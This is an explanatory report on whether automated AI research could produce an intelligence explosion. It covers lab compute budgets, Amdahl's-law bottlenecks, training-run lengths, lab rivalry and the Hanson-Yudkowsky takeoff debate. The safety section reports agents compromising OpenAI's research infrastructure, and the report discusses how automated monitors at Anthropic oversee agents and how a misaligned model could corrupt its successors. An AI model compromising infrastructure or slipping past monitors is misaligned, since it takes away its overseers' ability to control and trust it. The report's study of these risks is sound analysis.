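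Automated researchers are a newer use of compute. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its compute running coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but the rise gives little indication of how large it is now. According to The Decoder, agents' token use grew only about 22-fold over the same period. The agents may have moved to larger models that need more compute per token, or the two figures may cover different groups of staff.

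OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the median member of the company's research organisation used over $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. If 2,000 people averaged $2,000 a day, they would use $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. That is 3% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The real cost would be lower, since customer prices include a profit margin.

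In October, Epoch AI found that this use was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, 3% would become the entire budget in about five months. Before then, growth must slow, the agents must use much less compute, or OpenAI must take compute from other work.

Taking compute from experiments to run more automated researchers could slow the research it was meant to speed up. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the scenario that Lambert criticised, projects that a leading company will use only 5–10% of its compute to run automated researchers, with 35% going to their experiments and 20% to producing training data. So even in a forecast of explosive progress, most of the research compute goes to experiments and training data.

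A lab can reassign its chips far more quickly than it can build a data centre. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. If automated research suddenly became much more valuable, a lab could give it more chips within days.

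### Would labs put research before customers?

Lambert used how labs divide their compute to test the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that if a little more compute could produce extremely rapid progress, labs would give research priority over customers. If research's share of compute fell during the data-centre boom, that would be a sign that no such progress was available.

OpenAI's figures fit his prediction so far. Research received more than half of the company's compute in 2024 but only about half in 2025. Research compute still rose steeply. If research's share fell from two-thirds to half while the company's total compute quadrupled, research compute tripled.

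But the test is weaker than it seems, because a lab gains little by abandoning its customers. If OpenAI had moved all the chips serving customers to research in 2025, it would only have doubled its research compute. At the company's recent rate of growth, that compute doubles every six months anyway, and the company needs customers' money to sustain that growth. A lab that cared only about research might therefore still serve customers, unless it expected the decisive progress to come before the next delivery of chips.

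Anthropic's growth shows how quickly a lab can turn revenue into compute. According to Epoch AI, its annualised revenue grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026 and passed $47 billion. Its spending on compute rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. It also agreed to rent an entire data centre from its rival xAI, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Cunningham and colleagues model this effect as a second feedback loop, in which AI's economic output pays for more compute and relieves the shortage.

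A commenter on Lambert's essay raised a different objection, that faster research could free up as much compute as it uses by reducing the compute needed to run models. Suppose that half of a lab's chips serve customers and that the compute needed for a given service falls ninefold a year, the low end of the commenter's range. After six months, the same service needs a third as many chips, or about 17% of the lab's total. If automated researchers made a full year's progress in those six months, the service would need only about 6%. The lab could then give the researchers up to 11% of its chips and still have as many left for other work as it would have had without them.

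This works only if customers want the same service as before. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, and chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Axios points out that cheaper computing has led people to use so much more of it that total spending keeps rising. So the savings probably won't return to research automatically. Managers will have to choose between serving more paying customers and running more experiments with uncertain gains.

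The commenter also argued that today's split is weak evidence of what labs would do after full automation. That is fair, since most of the data come from before agents did much research. The share of compute going to research will become a better test as agents improve. If that share stays flat at a lab whose agents can do nearly all of the research, the managers presumably don't expect extra research compute to bring an intelligence explosion.

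### Twenty million researchers

Full automation could turn a lab's inference compute into an enormous workforce. The figure of 20 million researchers that Chan and colleagues give for OpenAI comes from one division:

10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

With a tenfold error either way, the answer is between 2 million and 200 million.

The method comes from an October 2025 calculation by Epoch AI, which put OpenAI's capacity at about 19 trillion tokens a day. The hard part is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work:

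| Measure of a day's work | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| Speed of human thought: 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks: 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain for a day | 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the first two to get 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The brain comparison gives a figure below that range. It is the least relevant, since nobody runs AI models by simulating brains, but it gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the choice of measure.

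These figures describe how much work the chips could do on tasks that models can already perform. Treating the result as a workforce of researchers assumes that an expert-level model would need about as much compute for each day of research as today's models. If it needed ten times as much, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 2 million. It also assumes that long projects use tokens at the same rate as short tasks, and that the lab uses all of its inference compute for research, leaving none to serve customers.

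There is also a reason to raise the estimate. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Chips have been getting better at the work agents require, so counting only their raw power would understate the growth of an automated workforce.

Whatever its size, the automated workforce would be short of chips for experiments. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, half of them for research. With 2,000 human researchers, that is around 435 each, whereas 20 million automated researchers would have one for every 23 of them. They could still do useful work without running experiments, such as reading results and checking code, but they couldn't all experiment the way human researchers do now.

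Actual use is far below Chan and colleagues' estimate. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. For 2,000 people, that would be about 6,000 agents working full time, or one for every 3,000 or so in the estimate. The supply of chips can't explain most of this gap. People still have to guide the agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. If agents stopped needing this help, the number at work could rise very quickly, and the lab would then run into the limits on compute.

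### Labs that run short

Chinese labs already face such limits. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have far less revenue to spend on compute.

US export controls also restrict which chips they can buy. But the shortage has not left all of them far behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI compared models' cybersecurity skills and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. It was the strongest model that anyone can download.

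But a lab probably needs much less compute to follow the leaders than to lead. Epoch AI notes that if most research spending goes on exploration, a rival that already knows what worked can get the same results far more cheaply. The small gap is therefore weak evidence about how fast a frontier lab could advance with so few chips.

A compute shortage could also make a lab release new models much less often, even if its researchers kept finding improvements at their old pace, because a training run on half as many chips takes about twice as long.

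## Finding the steps that more AI workers cannot speed up

Some steps in building a model take about as long with a million researchers as with a thousand. A training run is the clearest example, because each update to the model depends on the one before. As AI speeds up everything else, these steps take up a growing share of the total time and eventually limit how quickly new models can be built.

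Computer engineers describe this effect with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job becomes S times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then for the whole job:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the formula to scientific research. If AI did 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the research as a whole would go only about 1.65 times as fast.

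Suppose a lab takes 12 months to produce each new model, including a three-month training run. The other nine months are three-quarters of the cycle, so f is 0.75. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, it takes 0.9 months and the whole cycle takes 3.9 months, which is about three times as fast as before. Even if that work took no time, the training run would still take three months, so the cycle can't become more than four times as fast.

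A small difference in f, the share of work that AI can speed up, can greatly change the speed-up needed to double the overall pace. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its pace through staff productivity alone would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40-fold, given the fourfold gain its staff had reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making people about five times as fast would be enough. In Amdahl's formula, a fivefold speed-up doubles the overall pace if it applies to 62.5% of the cycle, but if only 51% can be sped up, doubling the pace takes a 40-fold speed-up. Neither estimate comes from this formula, but the formula shows how a modest disagreement about f could produce such a large gap.

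### Listing the steps

To apply Amdahl's law to a real lab, a forecaster has to list the steps of its cycle, time each one and estimate how much AI speeds it up. OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of agents into six phases of work, following a scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and training, analysing results, and communicating them. For a forecast, it helps to separate the long training run from smaller experiments and to add the safety tests before release. The figures in this example are invented:

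| Step | Months without AI | Speed-up from AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | 1 | none | 1 |
| Design and build | 4 | 10× | 0.4 |
| Run small experiments | 2 | 2× | 1 |
| Train the model | 3 | none | 3 |
| Analyse and share results | 1 | 5× | 0.2 |
| Test for safety and release | 1 | none | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 1.8× | 6.6 |

Agents that could design and build instantly would save this lab only another 0.4 months, while halving the training run would save 1.5 months. The best place to look for a bottleneck is therefore the step that still takes the most time, which is often one that AI has barely sped up.

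The list should record elapsed time rather than hours of labour. Reading a piece of code might take an hour, but it can be a week before anyone has time to read it. The forecaster should also count only the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. If a team writes its safety tests while the model trains, writing them faster doesn't bring the release forward.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job itself stays the same. In practice, a lab can do more of what has become cheap to make up for what is still scarce. For example, it might test ten ideas instead of asking its best researcher to pick one, if it has the chips. Tadepalli gives a more general formula for the case where AI can do some research tasks and has unlimited compute for them:

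maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, and it has to be below 1. If σ is 0, the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law, so automating 90% of tasks makes research at most ten times as fast. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, likewise finds that the effect of AI depends on how many tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A lab could work out its α from time sheets, but σ is much harder to observe.

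### How long training runs last

The training run appears to be the most important slow step. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 40% a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020.

Training runs will probably stop getting longer, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If a run goes on for too long, the rival can finish first or end up with a better model. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) used this argument to put the limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. On current trends, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

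A simple calculation reproduces the 8.6 months. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date. For each month it delays the training run, it loses a month of computing, but the remaining months become more productive. The best length for the run, in years, is 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. If each year algorithms improve threefold and chips 1.35-fold for the same money, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best run then lasts 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months.

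The same formula implies that an intelligence explosion would make long runs less attractive. A three-month run would be too long once algorithms improved more than about 40-fold a year. If software progress were ten times as fast as it is now, the best run would last about one month. So the three-month run in the Amdahl's law example is partly a choice, and a lab would have good reason to shorten it as its research sped up.

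However, a one-month run on the same chips uses only a third as much compute as a three-month run. The formula leaves out ideas that help mainly at large scale, as the transformer did, so a lab that kept shortening its runs might lose part of the benefit of its discoveries.

Labs have other ways to reduce the delays caused by long training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, or using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training. They add that nobody knows how far either approach can go. A lab could also start a new run every month, even if each takes three months. It would then finish a model every month, but each run would have a smaller share of the chips, and the lab would still have to wait three months to learn from any one model.

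Collecting new data can also cause delays. In mathematics and coding, a model can learn from whether its own attempts succeed, so it needs little outside data. In fields such as biology, it may have to wait for results from the physical world. This is more likely to delay progress in those fields than in AI research, where agents can test most changes on a computer.

### Research that has to happen in order

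Some work other than training runs also has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory making robots would not double its productivity within ten minutes, however many engineers it put on the task. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

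The growth equation that forecasters use for AI research allows for some duplicated work through its exponent λ, but it still permits any speed of progress given enough researchers. Trammell adds another quantity, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. Progress then depends on the supply of researchers or the number that these tools can make useful, whichever is smaller. If a lab's tools can keep at most 10,000 agents productive, running a million brings no gain until the tools improve.

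What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the tools get better:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows, the usual result holds, and an r above 1 produces accelerating progress.
- If they improve faster than technology as a whole but more slowly than the supply of researchers, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but it doesn't keep rising.

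In all of these cases, an explosion on fixed inputs still requires an r above 1, but in Trammell's model that is no longer enough to cause one.

AI agents could be easier to coordinate than people. New agents can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and can share code and records of experiments. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's agents are much less varied than a human team, though labs may eventually learn to train more varied ones.

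Nobody has good measurements of this limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for a fixed period. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show how many the tools can support. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the limit rises. The limit can't be measured from METR's earlier NanoGPT result, because those agents may have stalled for lack of good ideas rather than because of poor coordination.

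### The time between rounds

Amdahl's law limits how many times a year a lab can go around the feedback loop, but not how much the lab gains each time. Ord separates the two by defining generation time as the time one trip around the loop takes. The more familiar doubling time combines them, so a loop that doubles capability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months.

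Ord uses this distinction to work out when capability could become infinite at a finite date, as it does in some economic models. Infinitely many rounds would have to fit into a finite time, so the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years, the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so all the rounds together take four years. But if the rounds took one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and capability would stay finite at every date. The same is true if no round can be shorter than some minimum, however small.

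A proof in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies this to the growth equation. It shows that if each idea takes some fixed time to reach the automated workforce, capability never becomes infinite, however high r is. But growth can still be extremely fast, because software quality is eventually raised to the power r during each delay. If r is 1.4, the delay is three months and software is already 100 times as good as at the start, it would be about 630 times as good (100^1.4) three months later, and about 8,300 times as good after another three months. The proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements take effect immediately, and these could grow faster still.

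If each training run took three months, progress might come in four very large jumps a year. The length of the runs alone would not prevent an intelligence explosion in the sense that matters to governments.

Ord considers it quite plausible that progress will take a milder path, speeding up but then settling into steady exponential growth. This would happen if each round of improvement multiplies capability by about the same factor and the rounds reach a minimum length. If each round doubles capability, for example, shortening the rounds from 12 months to 3.9 raises growth from twofold to about eightfold a year, where it stays. That may still be uncomfortably fast. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

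Which path is more likely depends on whether the gain from each round grows, which the generation time does not show. But the generation time is one of the easier quantities to measure, and Ord suggests requiring labs to report it, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a lab's rounds were getting shorter while its gains per round held steady, outsiders would know that the acceleration must end when the rounds can't get any shorter. Burtsev adds that limits on coordination and parallel work may slow a lab before the delay does.

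### Choosing what to research

Many of the remaining delays involve people. Lambert's March 2026 Interconnects essay on "lossy self-improvement" names three frictions. Agents can automate only narrow kinds of research. Adding more agents brings diminishing benefits, partly because people have to direct them. And managers still have to decide which projects get expensive resources.

Lambert acknowledged in 2025 that agents can lower a single number, such as a model's error, and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch tool now lets them run experiments to do so. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, which a lab has to gain without making the model worse at other things.

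Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that fits this view, although the company uses it to show how capable agents have become. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

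Anthropic's comparison of models' and researchers' decisions tests judgement more directly. Mythos Preview's 64% success rate comes from 129 moments that Anthropic picked because the researcher had just taken a wrong turn. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled one of these two groups, the model would beat people overall only if more than two-thirds of human decisions were wrong turns. Another Claude model judged the answers, and it could see the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion. The test is good evidence that models can catch researchers' mistakes, but it does not show that models have better judgement than researchers in general.

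People still make most of the larger decisions. When Anthropic analysed how customers use its coding agent, it found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. OpenAI reports that high-level planning accounts for a "minimal fraction" of what its researchers' agents write. This may partly be because plans are shorter than code, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

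Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Discoveries such as the transformer come years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that. The company also argues that models may learn research judgement, just as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a while.

Lambert largely accepts the point about incremental work but questions whether such work is enough. He expects agents to be very good at improving existing methods, but doubts that they will find the next big change of approach, such as a way for models to keep learning after training. Scarce judgement could hold back an intelligence explosion for years if it requires several such changes, but would matter much less if better versions of current methods are enough.

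Anthropic also makes a weaker claim, that even if models never learn good judgement, there would be "compounding acceleration" if people chose directions and Claude did the rest. Amdahl's law suggests that the gain would be large but would happen only once. If choosing directions takes 5% of the work, automating the other 95% makes research up to 20 times as fast. To keep accelerating after that, the lab would have to keep reducing the human share or get more from each human decision.

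### Directing agents and checking their work

Lambert illustrates the limit on human attention with a single researcher, who gets a lot of help from running three or four agents on different parts of a problem. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day.

AI can also do the managing. One agent can split a project into tasks, give them to other agents and combine the results, so the researcher only has to set the goal. This is already happening, and OpenAI now includes agents started by other agents when it measures how much its researchers use agents. Lambert expects the managing agents to run into the same problem, because similar models produce similar ideas. That would limit how many agents are worth running, but the limit would no longer depend on how many tasks a person can think of.

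Anthropic's figures suggest that delegation to AI is growing fast. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. In over 90% of the work, AI collaborated closely with people or played a larger role than that, but Claude did none of the work entirely without people.

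If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. The actual speedup could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people still lead, or smaller, if the 26% is mostly tasks that nobody was waiting for. The rise from 1% is more informative than the 26% figure itself, because both figures come from the same kind of rating, but Claude's ratings of its own work need an outside check. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to monitor such figures.

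OpenAI's evidence also suggests that people ask their colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in one of the main internal support channels have also declined. Agents seem to have shortened the wait for technical help, although the agents still often need guidance on longer tasks.

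Checking the work is harder to delegate. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code, an eightfold increase in code would fill the whole working day. Similarly, Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue.

Anthropic's answer is an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to its code. The company tested the tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Those bugs had all got past the existing checks, so the tool is a useful addition. The test doesn't show whether it could replace human reviewers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught and the tool might have missed.

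People already see very little of what the agents do. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work each week for closer inspection, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. If people had to read all the flagged records, review would be a severe bottleneck. Anthropic has avoided this by relying on automated checks, so the speed of its research now depends partly on how much it is willing to trust them.

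### Deciding who gets the chips

A lab has to choose which ideas get a large share of its compute, and Lambert expects people to keep making that choice. Lambert doubts that labs would hand billions of dollars' worth of compute over to AI agents, whose early successes are small optimisations that cost less than $1 million a day to run. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems.

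Lambert doesn't consider this a large friction on its own, and that seems right for most research. Managers can give a group of agents a budget and look at the results a month later, rather than approve every experiment. The delay is more serious for the biggest training runs, where one bad decision can waste months of a lab's compute.

The time managers spend making decisions would take up a larger share of each cycle as the other steps got faster. Two weeks spent agreeing on the next big run is 4% of a 12-month cycle but 12% of a 3.9-month one. Managers could shorten the discussion or let a model decide, and they would be under more pressure to do so as waiting set them back further. Unlike training time, this delay exists only because the company wants people to make the decision.

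### Safety checks

Safety work can stop parts of a lab. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. After training resumed, researchers still had to reorganise their work to fit the new rules.

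Other research continued, and OpenAI used much of the computing on its Astra models during this period to test the new safeguards. When the company restricted Astra again in August, it moved most of the freed chips to other models. A safety check can therefore delay a particular model more than it delays the lab's research as a whole. It slows the feedback loop more if the delayed model would have done the next round of research.

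Labs could also use AI to speed up these checks, since models can write tests, search for dangerous behaviour and monitor other models far faster than people can. But OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned model could corrupt the development of its successors. If the same kind of model builds and approves the next system, a flaw could pass from one generation to the next without anyone noticing. A lab that wants people to check for such flaws has to wait for them to finish, even when every other step takes only days.

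## Judging whether splitting the field among rival labs slows it

Even a lab with no internal delays would have only part of the field's chips and researchers. Its rivals have the rest, and they use some of it to rediscover what another lab already knows. Copying can also slow research, because a lab earns less from an advance that its competitors match within months.

Rivalry might also stop any one lab from getting far ahead, but that wouldn't necessarily slow the field. If labs copied each other instantly, they would waste little effort and the field could move quickly, but no lab would lead by much. If nothing leaked, labs would waste more effort, but one that found a way to accelerate could keep the advantage to itself. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the pace of the field and the size of the lead separately.

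### What four separate labs lose

If four labs have equal numbers of researchers and chips but share nothing with each other, they make roughly the same discoveries at the same pace, so the best available model improves only as fast as one lab can improve it. Merging them multiplies research effort by four. In the growth equation, the speed of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, so the merged lab makes discoveries 4^λ times as fast. That is four times as fast if λ is 1, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.5, because many researchers in the merged lab would still repeat one another's work.

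Real labs learn from each other through papers, departing staff and clues in released products. If each lab can use a share s of its rivals' research, its effective effort is 1 + 3s times its own, and a merger speeds up discovery by (4/(1 + 3s))^λ:

| Share of rivals' research each lab can use | Gain from merging, λ = 0.5 | Gain from merging, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0× | 4.0× |
| A quarter | 1.5× | 2.3× |
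| Half | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| Three-quarters | 1.1× | 1.2× |

The speed-up would also fade as the merged lab used up the easy ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs at the leading labs triple every year. At that rate, each of the four labs would have four times its present inputs in about 15 months without merging. Unless progress had already become self-sustaining, the merger would give a head start of at most 15 months, and less if the labs were already copying each other.

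Nobody has measured s, but there is evidence that it is neither zero nor one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If they could just copy the leaders' methods, they would need far fewer experiments, so some of this work probably repeats what OpenAI or Anthropic has already done.

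Big advances spread faster. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Within seven months, a small academic team had nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

Some of the apparent waste is useful, because separate labs try different things. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes labs towards risky ideas that would save a lot of it, while a lab planning an enormous training run has more to lose from a failed experiment. A merged lab might not have tried some of those ideas.

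Fast copying by rivals could also weaken a lab's incentive to do research, though this effect is harder to see. If an advance brings a lab an extra $500 million in profit a month until rivals match it, it is worth $6 billion if matching it takes a year but only $2 billion if it takes four months. In the second case, a lab that cared only about this profit would not spend $3 billion to find the advance. But OpenAI's research compute kept rising steeply in 2025, when rivals were already copying reasoning models, so fast copying has not discouraged research much so far.

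### What a merged project could do

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that if the US government put private companies' AI chips under one organisation, consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and let training runs reach a given size about a year sooner. The two figures are consistent, because frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year.

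Berg and Ho's larger scenario adds spending on the scale of the Apollo programme at its peak, when it took 0.8% of US output. The same share today would be about $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027, such a project could do a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, roughly two years ahead of schedule. It would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, which they think the government could find.

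The spending part of this estimate is out of date. The biggest cloud companies are investing nearly $700 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, so $244 billion would no longer be an exceptional budget, and most of the gain would have to come from consolidation. Berg and Ho also point out that a lab has to work up to a much larger run through a series of smaller ones. GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

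A successful merger of followers would instead add a competitor at the frontier, dividing the field's effort among more labs there. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that countries other than the United States and China could probably build frontier models within a few years by pooling their compute. They would need much more investment to keep up after that. The report adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, although this includes people who now work for American companies and might not leave.

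### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could pull away

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, disagreed about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. They had written most of the book as blog posts in late 2008. Robin Hanson is an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who was among the first to write about the dangers of self-improving AI.

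Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and eventually can dominate most industries. The closest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted the team to use its own tools to build better ones, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools take thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users, and that a few big insights can't replace them.

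Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological race gets. The lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small when firms buy from each other, when information leaks, and when common standards help rivals use what leaks. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily by then. He expected AI developers to settle on similar designs too, and to overtake anyone who worked alone from scratch.

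Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, partly because Engelbart's team depended on other companies for its chips and electricity. He argued that improvements feed back more strongly when one project controls more of the chain. He imagined digital copies of human researchers running 10,000 times as fast as people, so a 50-minute lead would equal about a year of research. If the leading project then made its copies think 50% faster, they could discover further improvements before anyone else had the first one.

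Yudkowsky also expected such gains to stay with whoever made them. AI programs in 2008 had very different designs and hardly ever used knowledge that another program had learned. He thought it would usually be easier for an AI to change its own code than to adapt the change for an AI built differently.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each accepted a condition that would weaken his own case. Yudkowsky wrote that a group's 50% advantage would not compound much if most of the research it used came from outside. Hanson expected growth to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information became more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those between farmers. So their central disagreement is about whether a group's improvements compound faster than they leak to other groups.

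Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* uses a simple model in which an AI project divides its effort between improving its own algorithms, S, and earning money to buy hardware, H. Its capability depends on S^α × H^β. The project does best by putting α/(α + β) of its effort into algorithms, which is half if the two matter equally. This share stays the same however capable the project becomes, so it keeps trading with the outside world. If projects could also buy the best algorithms, a single winner would be unlikely, because rivals could buy them too. A large lead is much more plausible if each project keeps its algorithms secret.

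### Which of their premises hold today

Hanson was right that AI would need a great deal of content. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind could learn from a small group of programmers at first and from online data later, but frontier models learn from enormous amounts of text. The labs have also converged on one basic design, the transformer.

Yudkowsky's idea that AIs with different designs could hardly share what they had learned has held up worst. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on text written by its R1 model, and they picked up much of R1's skill at mathematics. Because they learned from text, their internals did not need to match R1's.

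Yudkowsky did better at predicting how general the systems would be. He doubted that an AI could do a job like biology research without being able to learn many others, and he rejected the future he took Hanson to predict, in which specialised AIs trade skills. Today's leading models are general, and few companies can build them. Interconnects describes two or three labs consolidating into an oligopoly, which is more than a single project but far from a worldwide economy of traders.

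The labs still buy their chips and power from other companies, so they can't grow independently of the wider economy in the way Yudkowsky feared. But they do their software research in-house, increasingly with their own models, and keep much of it secret, as Anthropic's redactions show. A software intelligence explosion would therefore fit Yudkowsky's argument better than Engelbart's tools did.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting AI to shoot ahead in weeks or hours rather than years. Hanson objected that this would require about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that his argument would still work if the process took two years. Hanson then pointed out that if the rest of the world noticed after one year, it would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its work secure for two years, though with difficulty.

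### Christiano's slightly worse systems

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made a different argument for gradual progress. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something first. If many groups are competing and the worse version is nearly as useful, one of them will build it before anyone builds the better one. So before anyone has an AI that is extremely good at improving itself, several companies should have AIs that are fairly good at it. Those systems will already have sped up research and much of the economy. The first excellent system would have a smaller advantage because it would be competing with others nearly as good.

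The weak point is the assumption that a slightly worse system is nearly as useful. Yudkowsky had compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows only if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. The reaction dies out just below that threshold, but at 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one, output can double in a tenth of a second.

But the reactor is fast because its generations are extremely short. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 generations. If each generation were a three-month training run, that would be nearly 300 years. An AI project that only just crossed the threshold would barely speed up, and a sudden takeoff would require the gain from each round to rise well above the threshold soon afterwards. That could happen if research ability improved in a jump. Yudkowsky observed that human brains are only about four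 times as large as chimpanzees', yet only humans developed advanced technology.

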